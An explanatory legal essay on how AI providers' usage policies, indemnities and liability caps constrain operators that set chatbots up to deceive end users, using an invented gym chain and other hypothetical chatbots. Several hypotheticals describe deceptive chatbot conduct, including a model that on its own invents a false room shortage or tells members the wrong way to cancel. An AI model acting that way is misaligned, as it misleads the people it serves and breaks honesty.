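# Model providers' usage policies and indemnities as limits on operators' deceptive deployments

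## Providers, operators, end users and the contracts between them

AI companies sell access to their models under contracts that limit how buyers may use them. A usage policy is the list of forbidden and conditional uses that accompanies such a contract. An indemnity is a promise by one side to cover the other's costs when an outsider brings a claim. The large AI companies' usage policies forbid businesses from using a model to mislead their own customers, and their indemnities partly determine who pays if a business does so anyway.

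A provider is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that develops a model and sells access to it. An operator is a business that builds a product on a provider's model and offers it to others, such as a bank with a help-desk chatbot. The contracts usually call the operator the "customer". The end user is the person who types into the bank's chat window. That person usually has no contract with the provider for that use, and may not know whose model the chatbot runs on.

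Operators have considerable control over what the model tells end users. Before each conversation, an operator's software sends the model a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that end users normally never see. In a few lines, the operator can restrict the chatbot to one subject or have it tell people something false. A deceptive deployment is a product that its operator has set up so that the model misleads end users, either by making false statements or by hiding that it is an AI. The term does not cover a chatbot that gets a fact wrong by accident, although the end user may have no way to tell the difference.

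### A gym chain's chatbot

Suppose a gym chain's website has a chatbot built on a provider's model. Members are entitled to cancel by chat, but the chain has instructed the chatbot to tell them they cannot. Some give up and others put it off, and over a year 5,000 members each pay $80 more than they otherwise would have, which gains the chain $400,000. The chain pays the provider $60,000 a year.

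The chain is invented and the figures are illustrative. Each member loses too little to make hiring a lawyer worthwhile, and the chain gains more than six times its yearly bill for the model.

### Which document binds whom

The main contract is the commercial terms between the provider and the operator, which cover payment, suspension, indemnities and limits on liability. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, in the version online in late November 2026, the operator may use the models in products for "its own customers and end users" and is responsible for all activity under its account. An operator accepts these terms by clicking or by starting to use the service. OpenAI's equivalent is the Services Agreement. The May 2025 copy defines an "End User" as anyone who uses the operator's application or gets access through its account, and it makes the operator responsible for what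 those people do. A newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' terms.

The usage policy is a separate document that gets its legal force from the commercial terms. Those terms incorporate the policy by reference, which means they name it and oblige the operator to follow it, so a breach of the policy is a breach of the contract. According to ConductAtlas, the present version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. Both forbid deceiving people, in different words and at very different length.

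In the May 2025 copy of the agreement, OpenAI binds each operator to the version of the policies in effect when the operator last made the agreement, placed an order or renewed. OpenAI kept that definition in a 2026 copy for US government buyers. An operator that last renewed in the spring of 2026 may therefore still be under the older list. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) does little to clarify which list applies, since OpenAI notes there that existing agreements continue to apply.

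Providers also publish service-specific terms, which add rules for particular products. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), an operator that uses the company's tool for creating synthetic voices from written prompts must clearly disclose that the speech is AI-generated, and must require its end users to comply as well. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, service-specific terms override the main contract where the two conflict. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement ranks the order form first, followed by the service-specific terms, the agreement itself and then the policies. An order form that allowed a use would therefore prevail over a usage policy that forbade it. This could happen in practice, because OpenAI reserves the right to grant chosen partners exceptions case by case, and Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for some government customers.

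Customers with enough bargaining power can change other parts of the contract too. A gym chain that signs up online gets OpenAI's standard terms. For US government customers, OpenAI accepts warranties from them instead of requiring them to indemnify it, and any suspension for a breach is subject to the government's own disputes procedure.

The operator also has a contract with its end users, which in the example is the membership agreement, perhaps with some website terms. The provider is not a party to this contract, but its own terms affect the relationship at a few points. Anthropic's commercial terms require the operator to notify its users that they should not rely on factual statements in the model's output without checking them. The gym chain could meet that duty with a line of small print under the chat window and leave the false answer about cancelling unchanged. It would still be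 in breach of the usage policy, but the notice is meant to address the model's mistakes and does nothing about an operator that wants the member to believe the falsehood.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which include its usage policy, are a contract between the company and the individual who uses its own app. Someone who asks Claude about gym contracts in that app has an agreement with Anthropic. If the same person asks the gym's chatbot, no such agreement covers the conversation, even if the chatbot runs on the same model.

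### Buying through a cloud company

An operator can buy access to a model through a cloud platform instead of directly from the provider. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from many developers through Bedrock, and Google does the same through Vertex AI. This adds a party, and how the contracts change depends on who the seller is.

According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic's models there are "sold by Anthropic". The operator accepts a version of Anthropic's commercial terms, dated 18 August 2025, that incorporates the usage policy, as the direct contract does. Under its customer agreement with AWS, the operator is also responsible for everything its end users do through its account. An undated archived copy of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* requires the operator to follow the cloud company's policies as well as Anthropic's. Our gym chain would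 then have to follow both companies' policies, and either company could cause it to lose access. For example, under the terms that Anthropic (2024) wrote for Vertex, the operator paid Google, but Anthropic could require Google to suspend it.

Using a model through a cloud platform also affects what the provider can see. Anthropic states that the technology it supplies for Bedrock and Vertex does not give it access to the operator's inputs or outputs, except with what it calls "Covered Models", where it may keep and review them for safety. With other models, Anthropic may be unable to see conversations that break its ban on deceiving people.

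Other developers on Bedrock have made different arrangements. Cohere, a Canadian developer, sells its own models there and treats any breach by an end user as a breach by the operator. Alibaba's Qwen models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them without Alibaba's servers. AWS sells these models itself, and the operator accepts the licence that Alibaba published with each one.

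Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required prior approval for businesses that pass on direct access to its models, but not for applications that only use a model to power their own features. The gym's chatbot falls under this exemption, so it could go live without OpenAI reviewing it. In November 2022, OpenAI also dropped its requirement to register applications, and it has since relied on automated and manual monitoring to find violations.

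### Warranty, indemnity, liability cap, suspension

A warranty is a promise that something is true or that a service will perform as described, and the other side has a claim if the promise is broken. Providers warrant very little. Anthropic essentially promises that it has the authority to enter into the contract, and it supplies the service and its outputs "as is". In May 2025 OpenAI went further and warranted that its services would match their documentation. Neither company promises operators that the model's outputs will be accurate.

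An indemnity covers claims by people outside the contract. If a gym member sued the provider over the chatbot's false answer, an indemnity from the gym chain could require the chain to take over the provider's defence and pay what the court awarded. Providers also indemnify operators, but mostly against claims that the service or its outputs infringe someone's intellectual property, which doesn't help an operator accused of lying to its members.

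The liability cap limits what one party can owe the other under the contract. Anthropic sets it at the fees paid in the previous twelve months, which for the gym chain comes to $60,000, and OpenAI used the same measure in May 2025. Both exempt indemnities from the cap, so an operator can owe its provider well over a year's fees. The cap does not bind people outside the contract, so a member who sues the gym chain can recover whatever the law allows.

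Anthropic may suspend an operator's access if it "reasonably believes" that the operator or any of its users is violating the usage policy. It need only make reasonable efforts to give notice, and it owes nothing for the resulting losses. Ending the contract for a breach is slower because the operator first gets thirty days to fix it. Suspension is therefore the remedy most likely to matter in practice, since it also requires no arbitrator or proof of loss. If the gym chain were suspended, its chat window would stop working until it changed its instructions or its supplier. OpenAI had similar powers under its May 2025 agreement, and could also ask an operator to suspend a single end user's account.

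### Why a gym member cannot enforce the usage policy

A member who discovers the deception and asks a court to enforce the provider's usage policy will usually fail, even though the policy forbids deceiving people. Under the principle of privity, a contract gives rights only to the parties who made it, in this case the provider and the gym chain. American courts make an exception for intended third-party beneficiaries, outsiders to whom the two parties meant to give enforceable rights.

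OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has "no intended third-party beneficiaries," and the parties state that nothing in it gives any outsider a right to sue. The clause remains in the 2026 copy for government buyers.

Anthropic's commercial terms have no such clause. A lawyer for an end user could therefore argue that end users have a right to sue under Anthropic's rules for high-risk uses, such as medical advice or credit decisions, because Anthropic describes those rules as "meant to protect individuals". The argument looks weak, because a rule can protect people without letting them sue, and the rest of the contract suggests that end users can't. The agreement is for the benefit of "the parties" and their successors, disputes go to arbitration between them, and Anthropic can change the text at thirty days' notice. The argument looks weaker still for the gym's members, because cancelling a gym membership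 is not on the list of high-risk uses.

Anthropic's usage policy and its commercial terms use the word "user" differently. The policy applies to "anyone who submits inputs" to Anthropic's products and calls all of these people "users", from developers writing software to the end users of products that integrate Claude. The gym chain and the member asking it how to cancel are both users in this sense. The commercial terms reserve the capitalised word "Users" for the operator's customers and end users, and call the operator "Customer". Being a user under the policy mostly gives the member duties, although a reader who starts with the policy could easily conclude that it gives her some standing. She must not misuse the model, and Anthropic may limit or end her access if she does. Nothing in the policy entitles her to make Anthropic act against the gym.

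The provider therefore decides whether to enforce the ban on the member's behalf. It "may" warn, throttle or suspend, but it has not promised her that it will. Regardless of the provider's terms, she keeps her rights against the gym under the membership agreement and consumer law, and public authorities can act for her.

The gym chain's case, like that of real operators in its position, raises the questions of what providers forbid an operator to do to end users, who pays if the operator does it anyway, and whether an operator that wants to deceive people gives up the idea or takes its chatbot to a supplier with looser rules.

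## What the usage policies forbid operators to do to end users

The gym chain's chatbot breaks the usage policies of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic bans specific kinds of deception in several lists and also requires operators to tell people that they are talking to an AI. OpenAI relies on one broad sentence and a few examples. The two approaches lead to the same result for an outright lie, but they can lead to different results when an operator misleads people by leaving something out.

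### Anthropic's rules on deceptive products and fake humans

Anthropic's policy that took effect on 12 November 2026 has fifteen headings of prohibitions that apply to every user and every use. The item that best fits a dishonest business chatbot, listed under fraud, forbids operators to deploy a product that "uses subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques to distort behavior by impairing decision-making". The product must therefore use one of these kinds of technique, and the technique must change what people do by making them decide worse. Nobody has to prove that a user lost money. The gym's false answer seems to meet these conditions, since a member who believes that she cannot cancel by chat keeps paying for that reason.

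Most deception works by giving false premises to someone whose reasoning is sound. A lawyer for the gym might argue that a misinformed member can still reason perfectly well, and that "impairing decision-making" means something closer to confusion or compulsion. Under that reading, the word "deceptive" would have almost no effect.

The other items under fraud fit the gym less well. Anthropic bans helping to sell "fraudulent or deceptive products", which describes a worthless supplement better than a genuine gym membership with a chatbot that lies. It also bans deceptive or abusive practices that exploit individuals, such as pyramid schemes, predatory lending and abusive debt collection. Under a different heading, it bans products that use deceptive techniques "with the intent of causing emotional harm", but an operator that wants money will rarely have that intent.

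Anthropic's rules on disinformation may also cover the gym, because they forbid misleading information about laws and procedures, and cancelling a membership is a procedure. The June 2024 version was clearer, since it referred to procedures and standards established by "an institution, entity or governing body", which includes a gym chain. The current wording does not specify whose procedures count.

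Anthropic's current usage policy bans posing as a human in two places. The disinformation section forbids fake personas used to convince people they are interacting with a human. A new section on deceptive campaigns repeats the ban, and its examples include fake reviews and "bots that claim to be human". Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the company had already prohibited such campaigns, but in rules scattered across the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Anthropic wrote the new section after seeing state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites.

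Most of the new section suits networks of that kind, but its item on fake personas requires no network, and Anthropic states that the section applies to commercial as well as political deception. An operator would therefore have a weak argument that one shop's chatbot is exempt because it is not a "campaign", the term used in the section's heading.

One of its items affects end users indirectly. Luis Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, describes a new ban on manipulating the sources that search engines and AI systems use for their answers. Suppose the gym chain used Claude to build a dozen fitness-review sites that looked independent and all recommended the chain. Someone who asked an unrelated company's chatbot for a good local gym could then get a recommendation that the chain had in effect written. The chain would be in breach of the policy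 even if its own chatbot were completely honest.

Anthropic also forbids any use that violates applicable law, so an operator that breaks a consumer-protection statute breaks the usage policy too, even if none of the items on deception applies. How much this adds to those items depends on the country.

### OpenAI's general ban

Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI's usage policy has prohibited using its services "to manipulate or deceive people" or to exploit their vulnerabilities. Its examples include "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". The prohibition does not mention impaired decisions and has no exception for fiction or parody. The gym's chatbot breaches the policy because it deceives people.

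This breadth makes the ban easy to apply to schemes that nobody foresaw, but it gives honest operators little guidance on where selling ends and manipulation begins. For example, a chatbot might answer a member's request to cancel by saying that most people who take a month's break come back happier. OpenAI offers no test for whether that is manipulation. In practice, OpenAI's reviewers decide, although an operator can appeal.

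OpenAI has narrower rules for a few kinds of deception. Operators may not "state or imply that the AI itself holds professional credentials or authorization", so a chatbot cannot present itself as a registered dietitian. This rule is newer than the October 2025 version of the policy, which required a licensed professional's involvement in tailored legal or medical advice but had no rule on what the AI claimed to be. Both versions forbid using someone's likeness or voice without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic.

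OpenAI's service terms of 13 November 2026 require people who publish a GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT that runs inside OpenAI's own app, to ensure that everything they publish about it is "complete, accurate, and not misleading". The duty of completeness goes beyond anything in the usage policies, but it covers only descriptions of the GPT, not what the GPT tells people in conversation. It does not apply to the gym chain, which runs its chatbot on its own website.

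In the 2025 copy of the Services Agreement, OpenAI also forbids any use that breaks the law.

### Google's policy and two resellers

The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy was closer to Anthropic's in method. It prohibited a short list of misleading activities, covering scams and other deceptive actions, impersonation without disclosure, and passing off generated content as solely the work of a human. Most of these prohibitions applied only when the purpose was to deceive. The policy did not separately require a chatbot to identify itself as an AI.

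Resellers tend to pass the developer's rules on to the buyer. For example, under the terms for US government agencies that buy Claude through the reseller Carahsoft, the agency and its users may use the service only in compliance with Anthropic's usage policy, including its rules on deception.

Platforms that pass on a model provider's policies can end up hosting outdated copies. Databricks, a cloud data platform, includes OpenAI's October 2025 policies in its documentation. The ban on manipulating and deceiving people is word for word the same in that copy, but an operator who read only that version would miss the newer rule about professional credentials.

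### The duty to tell people they are talking to an AI

In 2023 both companies expressly required chatbots to identify themselves as AI. A third party's copy of the February 2023 policies shows that OpenAI required automated systems, "including conversational AI and chatbots", to disclose to users that they were interacting with an AI system. OpenAI also required consumer products in medicine, finance, law and news to carry a disclaimer about the use of AI and its limitations. In its March 2023 terms, OpenAI (2023) forbade customers to represent output as human-generated when it was not.

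Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), which took effect that September, contained a similar pair of rules. A business whose customers interacted directly with the model had to tell them that it was an AI, and nobody could use the model's output to convince a person that they were communicating with another person. An operator could break the first rule by keeping quiet, but it broke the second only if it tried to make someone believe they were talking to a human.

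In June 2024, Anthropic applied the duty to tell users they are talking to an AI to "all customer-facing chatbots", including any external-facing or interactive AI agent. The current policy requires this notice at least at the beginning of each chat session or in the product interface, so an opening line or a permanent label above the chat window is enough.

In 2024 the duty applied to "customer-facing" chatbots and agents that communicate with external users, but it now applies to "consumer-facing" ones. The change may matter for sales between businesses. An AI agent that negotiates with another company's purchasing department is clearly customer-facing, but it is doubtful that it is consumer-facing. The narrowing may well be deliberate, since Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) had already limited the duties for high-risk uses to outputs that reach consumers. The agent still may not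 claim to be human, because that ban protects everyone.

Anthropic has also dropped a disclosure duty for published material. As Rijo points out, it used to class automatically generated content for external publication as high-risk, which meant human review and a notice that AI was involved. Such content has not been on the high-risk list since 12 November, so a retailer whose website carries AI-written buying guides may no longer need to label them under Anthropic's rules. In the eleven areas still on the list, such as credit, insurance and medical advice, the person concerned must be "clearly told" that AI produced the recommendation.

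By contrast, OpenAI's policies of 29 October 2025 no longer contained the express duty on chatbots, and the changelog at the foot of the page does not list its removal. OpenAI had made two other revisions since February 2023, in January 2024 and January 2025. The October 2025 rewrite is the most likely of the three to have removed the duty, because it replaced OpenAI's service-specific guidance with what the company called "a universal set of policies".

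The disclosure duty for chatbots does not seem to have moved to another of OpenAI's current documents. The usage policies now in force do not include it, and OpenAI's summary of November's changes does not mention disclosure or deception. The service terms require disclosure only for synthetic voices, where operators also may not remove OpenAI's markers of AI origin. OpenAI's undated *Sharing & publication policy* is about content that people share or stream. It requires them to mark output as AI-generated "in a way no user could reasonably miss or misunderstand", which would be a demanding standard if it applied to chatbots.

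For an ordinary chatbot on OpenAI's models, only the general ban on deceiving people remains. The ban plainly covers a bot that says "yes" when someone asks whether it is human, but much less clearly covers one that is never asked and never raises the subject. OpenAI could argue that letting customers keep believing they are talking to a member of staff is deception in any ordinary sense. The operator could answer that OpenAI once had an express rule for exactly this situation and removed it. I find no text in either policy that settles the point, and in some places a statute will require disclosure anyway.

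### What an operator may keep to itself

Operators may give a chatbot a name and a personality. Anthropic forbids fake personas only when intended to mislead people, for instance about who is behind a message or whether they are dealing with a human. A cheerful chatbot called Ava that is labeled as an AI misleads nobody on those points. OpenAI has no rule against invented characters either.

Personas modelled on real people are riskier. In February 2023 OpenAI required the person's explicit consent or a clear label such as "parody", except for chatbots depicting historical public figures. It now forbids using a person's likeness without permission in ways that could confuse people about authenticity. Anthropic permits parody, satire and fiction if the operator clearly discloses them as such.

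An operator need not reveal whose model it uses. Anthropic states that the AI notice "does not need to identify Anthropic, Claude, or the model used", and OpenAI does not ask operators to name it. A bank may have ordinary commercial reasons to stay silent, such as keeping its supplier from competitors or being able to change models without rewriting its website. But if a customer asks which model the bank uses and the chatbot names the wrong company, it has deceived her, and OpenAI's general ban has no exception for lies that do little harm.

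Operators can also keep the system prompt confidential, as neither company requires them to show it to end users. Most of what system prompts contain is harmless, and some of it is worth protecting, such as a shop's rules for when to offer a discount. But the same confidentiality hides the gym's instruction to give a false answer about cancelling.

### Exceptions by agreement

Both companies can relax their rules for particular customers. Anthropic may do so by contract with "certain governmental customers", fitting the restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal authorities. It may do this only if it judges the contract's restrictions and the safeguards adequate to deal with the potential harms. Anthropic was already using this wording in June 2024.

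The clause does not list which prohibitions are negotiable, and it does not exclude those on deception. A public agency could therefore ask for an exception to run a chatbot that poses as a gullible pensioner to waste telephone fraudsters' time. The gym chain could not, because it is not a governmental customer. Private companies can apply to Anthropic's verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, but these adjust the technical safeguards in those fields and do not allow anyone to mislead customers.

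OpenAI's exceptions are open to a wider group. OpenAI may grant them to "specific partners" case by case because it believes some prohibited uses benefit society if they have appropriate safeguards. It considers who the partner is, what the partner proposes to do, how the partner will limit the risks and what commitments the partner makes. OpenAI may require written terms, and each approval covers only that partner, use and set of conditions.

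OpenAI's example of an exception is national security work, but the wording would also allow one for a university laboratory. Psychologists sometimes need volunteers to believe that they are chatting with a person, and they explain the truth afterwards. A company that wants to deceive its members to keep them from cancelling would have trouble describing how that benefits society. Neither policy provides for publishing the exceptions, so an end user cannot check whether a provider has permitted a chatbot to mislead her.

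### Six chatbots under the two policies

The gym's chatbot is the easiest case. It breaches Anthropic's ban on deceptive techniques that impair decisions, and arguably its ban on misleading information about procedures. It also counts as deceit under OpenAI's policy. If the law entitles members to cancel by chat, the chain also breaches both companies' rules against unlawful use. Labeling the chatbot as AI would not change any of this, because the breaches lie in what it tells members.

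A hotel's chatbot might warn that only two rooms are left at this price when there are forty. The invented shortage hurries people into booking, so it falls under Anthropic's ban on distorting behaviour by impairing decision-making, and OpenAI bans it as deceit. In June 2024 Anthropic's policy also mentioned "high-pressure sales tactics", though only as a feature of pyramid schemes and other deceptive business models, and it no longer contains those words. A true warning that two rooms are left would breach neither policy, even if it hurried the guest into booking.

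The hotel may have told an AI agent only to fill the rooms, and the model may have made up the shortage by itself. Anthropic makes operators responsible for ensuring that the agents they build comply with its policy, so the hotel could not excuse itself by blaming the model. But Anthropic might consider whether the hotel meant to deceive anyone when deciding between a warning and a suspension.

If a companion app's character insists that it is a real woman living in Leeds, and the user believes it, the app breaches Anthropic's ban on bots that claim to be human. The app also breaches Anthropic's requirement to disclose that the user is talking to an AI, unless a notice appears at the start of the session or in the interface. OpenAI has no such disclosure requirement, but its general ban on deceiving people also forbids the character's claim.

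Role-play makes this case harder. Many users of companion apps know that the character is an AI and want it to stay in character. Anthropic's exception for clearly disclosed fiction appears to allow this, and users who know the story is fiction are not misled. But a user may stop playing and seriously ask whether they are talking to a person, and neither policy has a rule for that. The better reading is that answering "yes" would then be a lie, because the fiction protects the operator only while the user understands it to be fiction.

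A chatbot that opens with "Hi, I'm Emma" under a banner reading "AI assistant" complies with both policies. Neither forbids the human name, and the banner satisfies Anthropic's requirement of a notice in the interface. An operator could still undermine the banner by printing it in pale grey, adding a photograph of a smiling employee, and having Emma apologise for being slow because she has just come back from lunch. Anthropic asks that people be "clearly" told about AI in high-risk areas but does not use that word in its rule for chatbots, so a faint banner might pass. The remark about lunch would be a violation because it implies that Emma is human, which is also deceptive in OpenAI's terms.

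The policies do not clearly cover some omissions. For example, a broadband company's chatbot might recommend the company's own £40 package without mentioning that a rival charges £30 for the same speed. The chatbot has said nothing false, and customers do not generally expect a shop to advertise its competitors. The operator would break the rules if a customer asked whether she could get the same speed for less elsewhere and the chatbot said no. A reply such as "I can only help with our own packages" would be allowed. The omission would also break the rules if the company presented the chatbot as an impartial comparison service, because customers would then be misled.

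The last chatbot is a shopping assistant that ranks products by the commission their makers pay and does not tell the shopper. Anthropic's rule on hidden sponsorship covers messages meant to influence "public opinion, officials, or other decision-makers". Next to "officials", "decision-makers" more naturally refers to people who decide for others than to shoppers choosing for themselves. Anthropic's ban on deceptive techniques fits better. Both that ban and OpenAI's ban on deceit would apply if the assistant called its choices independent or unbiased.

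No clause clearly covers an assistant that only says "here are my top three". Arguably, a recommendation implies an honest opinion, so a paid one is deceptive unless the shopper knows about the payment. I think that argument is right as a matter of ordinary honesty, but neither company has written it down. An operator is more likely to find a definite rule in the advertising law of the country where it sells, and breaking that law would also violate the usage policy's ban on unlawful use.

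## Who pays when an operator's chatbot deceives someone

Breaking a usage policy does not by itself cost an operator money. When someone demands compensation, the commercial terms determine whether the provider or the operator pays, mainly through two indemnities. The provider indemnifies the operator against intellectual property (IP) claims, and the operator indemnifies the provider against claims that come from misuse of the model.

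Under either indemnity, the side that pays also runs the defence. Anthropic's terms let that side choose the lawyers, set the strategy and decide whether to settle. The other side can reject a settlement only if the settlement would require it to admit wrongdoing or take on a continuing obligation. OpenAI's January 2026 agreement gives the paying side "sole control of defense and settlement", as quoted by ConductAtlas (2026).

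### What the operator promises the provider

Under section K.2 of Anthropic's terms, the operator must defend Anthropic against outsiders' claims related to any use of the service that violates the usage policy, the service-specific terms or a few other restrictions, such as the ban on reverse engineering. The operator must also defend Anthropic against claims related to "Inputs", which are everything the operator or its users submit to the model, including the system prompt. A member's claim over the false answer about cancelling therefore relates to one of the gym's inputs, whether or not anyone proves a breach of the usage policy.

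Anthropic could argue that an indemnity for claims related to inputs covers every claim about a chatbot's answers, since each answer responds to some input. An arbitrator might well reject that argument, because Anthropic would hardly have needed to mention policy violations separately if all claims about a chatbot related to its inputs.

OpenAI's indemnity is just as broad, and explicitly so. Section 13.2 of the May 2025 copy requires the operator to indemnify OpenAI, its affiliates and its licensors against claims related to use in breach of the agreement, to "Customer Applications" or to "Customer Content". A customer application is any product the operator has connected to OpenAI's models, and customer content means both inputs and outputs. The gym therefore owes the indemnity for any claim related to its chatbot, even if it followed every rule.

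This promise used to be slightly narrower. OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023), dated 14 November, mentioned inputs but not outputs. The Services Agreement replaced them on 31 May 2025, according to *New OpenAI Services Agreement* (2025), a notice on OpenAI's developer forum. The change makes little difference to the gym, whose chatbot already counted as a customer application under the older terms. It matters more to a company that has built no product but whose staff draft letters with ChatGPT.

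The two providers differ more on cases where the provider is at fault. Under Anthropic's section K.3, neither side has to defend or pay to the extent that the allegation arises from the other side's "fraud, willful misconduct, violations of law, or breach of the Agreement". OpenAI's May 2025 copy has no such exclusion. Courts tend to read indemnities narrowly when the party seeking cover caused the harm, so an operator using OpenAI could still dispute the claim, but it would have to rely on case law rather than its contract.

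Both providers also make the operator responsible for what its end users do. Suppose a member gets the gym's chatbot to write messages for a rental scam, and a victim sues the provider. The gym would have to take over the defence, although it had no part in the scam and may not have known about it. Under both contracts, the indemnities continue after the agreement ends, so a chain that moved its chatbot to another supplier in March could still receive a demand in September about conversations from January.

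### What the provider promises the operator

For its part, Anthropic agrees in section K.1 to defend the operator against claims that its paid use of the service, or the resulting output, violates someone's IP rights. The indemnity also covers claims about the data Anthropic used to train its models. The word "paid" may exclude an operator on a free-credit trial. The use must also be "in accordance with these Terms", a condition that operators who deceive people will have trouble meeting.

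OpenAI splits its indemnity between two documents. Section 13.1 of the main agreement covers claims that the services themselves infringe IP rights, but it excludes claims arising from customer content, which includes the model's output. Under that section alone, the gym would have no cover if its chatbot reproduced a page from somebody's book. The service terms extend the indemnity to claims that the operator's use or distribution of output infringes IP rights. They prevail over the main agreement, so the exclusion does not cancel this cover.

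In May 2025 OpenAI also promised not to reduce this output cover materially without the operator's written agreement. It has since launched Prompt-to-Voice, a tool for creating synthetic voices, without indemnifying its output. ConductAtlas (2026) dates the tool's terms to 17 October. OpenAI could reasonably reply that leaving out a new tool takes nothing away from existing customers. But a gym that used the tool for its telephone line would have no indemnity from OpenAI if an actor or a record company objected to the voice. Test versions of OpenAI's features, which it calls beta services, have no cover either.

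Microsoft and Google made similar promises in 2023. In September, Microsoft announced cover for customers using its Copilot assistants, and it soon extended this to businesses building on OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. Customers had to keep required safeguards, such as content filters, in place and could not be trying to infringe. In October, Google's cloud division offered cover for claims about its training data and about the output of listed services. The output cover excluded customers who intentionally used the model to infringe other people's rights.

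Microsoft and Google, like Anthropic and OpenAI, offered indemnities because business customers worried at the time that authors and artists would sue anyone who used the models. None of the four promised to pay if an operator's chatbot gave a customer a false answer about, for example, cancelling a gym membership.

### Liability caps and excluded losses

When provider and operator claim against each other, Section L.3 of Anthropic's terms excludes some kinds of loss entirely, including lost profits, revenue and goodwill and the cost of buying a substitute service. This applies in addition to the cap of twelve months' fees. Anthropic does not specify the date from which it counts back the twelve months, so if an operator stopped being a customer more than a year before bringing its claim, Anthropic could argue that the cap is zero. OpenAI avoids this problem by counting back from the event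 that gave rise to the liability.

The liability cap and the ban on claiming indirect losses protect both the provider and the operator, and Anthropic lifts them only for indemnities. OpenAI's section 14 has more exceptions. Its cap also does not apply to unpaid fees or to a party's "gross negligence or willful misconduct", and an instruction to lie to members looks like wilful misconduct. Its ban on claiming indirect losses has separate exceptions, including the operator's breach of the use restrictions, and those restrictions include the usage policies.

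Suppose a newspaper reports on the gym's chatbot, and another of the provider's customers cancels a contract that would have earned the provider $300,000 in profit. The indemnity does not apply because no outsider has sued. Anthropic could not recover the lost profit from the gym, and could recover its other losses only up to $60,000. OpenAI could claim the whole $300,000 if it proved that the gym's deception was wilful and caused the cancellation. The exceptions also allow an operator to claim indirect losses from OpenAI if OpenAI breaches its security commitments.

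OpenAI has kept the exceptions to the cap unchanged. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes them from the January 2026 agreement, and the wording is identical to the May 2025 copy. The January agreement was still online on 21 October, the date of the latest capture in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026).

In November 2023 OpenAI exempted indemnities from both the cap and the ban on recovering indirect losses, but by May 2025 it exempted them only from the cap. An operator that obeyed the rules but still owed OpenAI an indemnity might now argue that it need not reimburse punitive damages, which a court adds as punishment. The gym could not use this argument, because its breach of the usage policies lifts the ban.

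OpenAI sets other caps for particular products. Its *Healthcare Addendum*, which covers customers handling patient data, caps liability at $1 million or three times the last year's fees, whichever is greater. A clinic that paid as much as our gym could claim up to $1 million, almost seventeen times the gym's limit. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* limit its liability to $1,000, while merchants must indemnify OpenAI. For US government buyers, OpenAI keeps the twelve-month cap but states that it does not apply to fraud, to injury or death caused by negligence, or to anything else for which the law forbids excluding liability. Ordinary customers get only the phrase "to the fullest extent permitted by law", which may have much the same effect in court but gives them less to cite in a negotiation.

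### How common these terms are

In March 2025, Stanford's CodeX centre for legal technology published figures from TermScout, a contract analysis company, showing that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability. Only 33% offered customers an indemnity for IP claims, and only 17% warranted that the product would match its documentation.

By these figures, Anthropic and OpenAI offer their customers better IP protection than most AI vendors do. OpenAI is also one of the few vendors with a documentation warranty, which Anthropic does not offer. An operator that compares only these two companies could easily mistake their IP cover for an industry standard. But "AI vendor" includes sellers of finished tools as well as model developers, and a small vendor that rents its model from another company may be unable to promise much about how that model was trained.

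ConductAtlas has broader but less useful counts. In its *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages*, 292 of 352 platforms have a clause excluding these damages, and 281 of 343 have exceptions to a liability cap. The platforms include shops and dating apps. The clauses are also loosely sorted, since one example under indirect damages is a reminder from the teaching site Skillshare that outside companies are responsible for their own privacy practices. At most, the counts suggest that companies of all kinds limit their liability online.

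### When members sue the provider

Suppose the gym's 5,000 members sue the provider together. The law may not give them a claim against a company that only supplied the model, but assume it does and a court awards them their full loss of $400,000. The provider's defence costs another $150,000.

If the provider is OpenAI, the gym owes all $550,000, more than nine times what it pays for the model in a year. The twelve-month cap does not limit this amount, because indemnities are exempt. If the members had also sued the gym, they could not have collected the same $80 twice, but the gym would have paid in either case.

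The gym would also run OpenAI's defence, which could be awkward because their best arguments conflict. The gym would argue that the model invented the answer about cancelling, while OpenAI would argue that the gym instructed the model to give it. A lawyer chosen by the gym is poorly placed to make OpenAI's argument in court. OpenAI can join the defence with its own lawyers at its own expense, and a provider with a reputation to protect probably would.

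The members can win against Anthropic only by showing that Anthropic itself broke some legal duty. If every such breach counts as one of Anthropic's "violations of law", the exclusion for the provider's own fault would free the gym from paying whenever the members win, and the indemnity would cover little more than the cost of defending claims that fail.

The words "to the extent" allow a more sensible reading, in which an arbitrator could separate the harm that followed from the gym's instruction from any harm that Anthropic added. Suppose Anthropic had ignored 200 complaints about the chatbot, and the arbitrator attributed a quarter of the members' loss to that. The gym would then owe $300,000 of the award and Anthropic would bear $100,000. This reading leaves the indemnity with a purpose and fits an exclusion that applies to both sides.

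### When the model lies against instructions

Now suppose the gym is honest. Its system prompt tells the chatbot to explain how to cancel by chat, but for a year the model tells members they have to send a letter. When the gym discovers this, it refunds the $400,000. Bad publicity also costs it $100,000 in memberships. The gym wants the provider to pay.

A claim against a model provider for breach of contract requires a promise that the provider has broken. Anthropic does not warrant that outputs are accurate, and it makes the operator responsible for judging whether they suit the purpose before sharing them. Such a claim against Anthropic would therefore probably fail before anyone calculated the loss.

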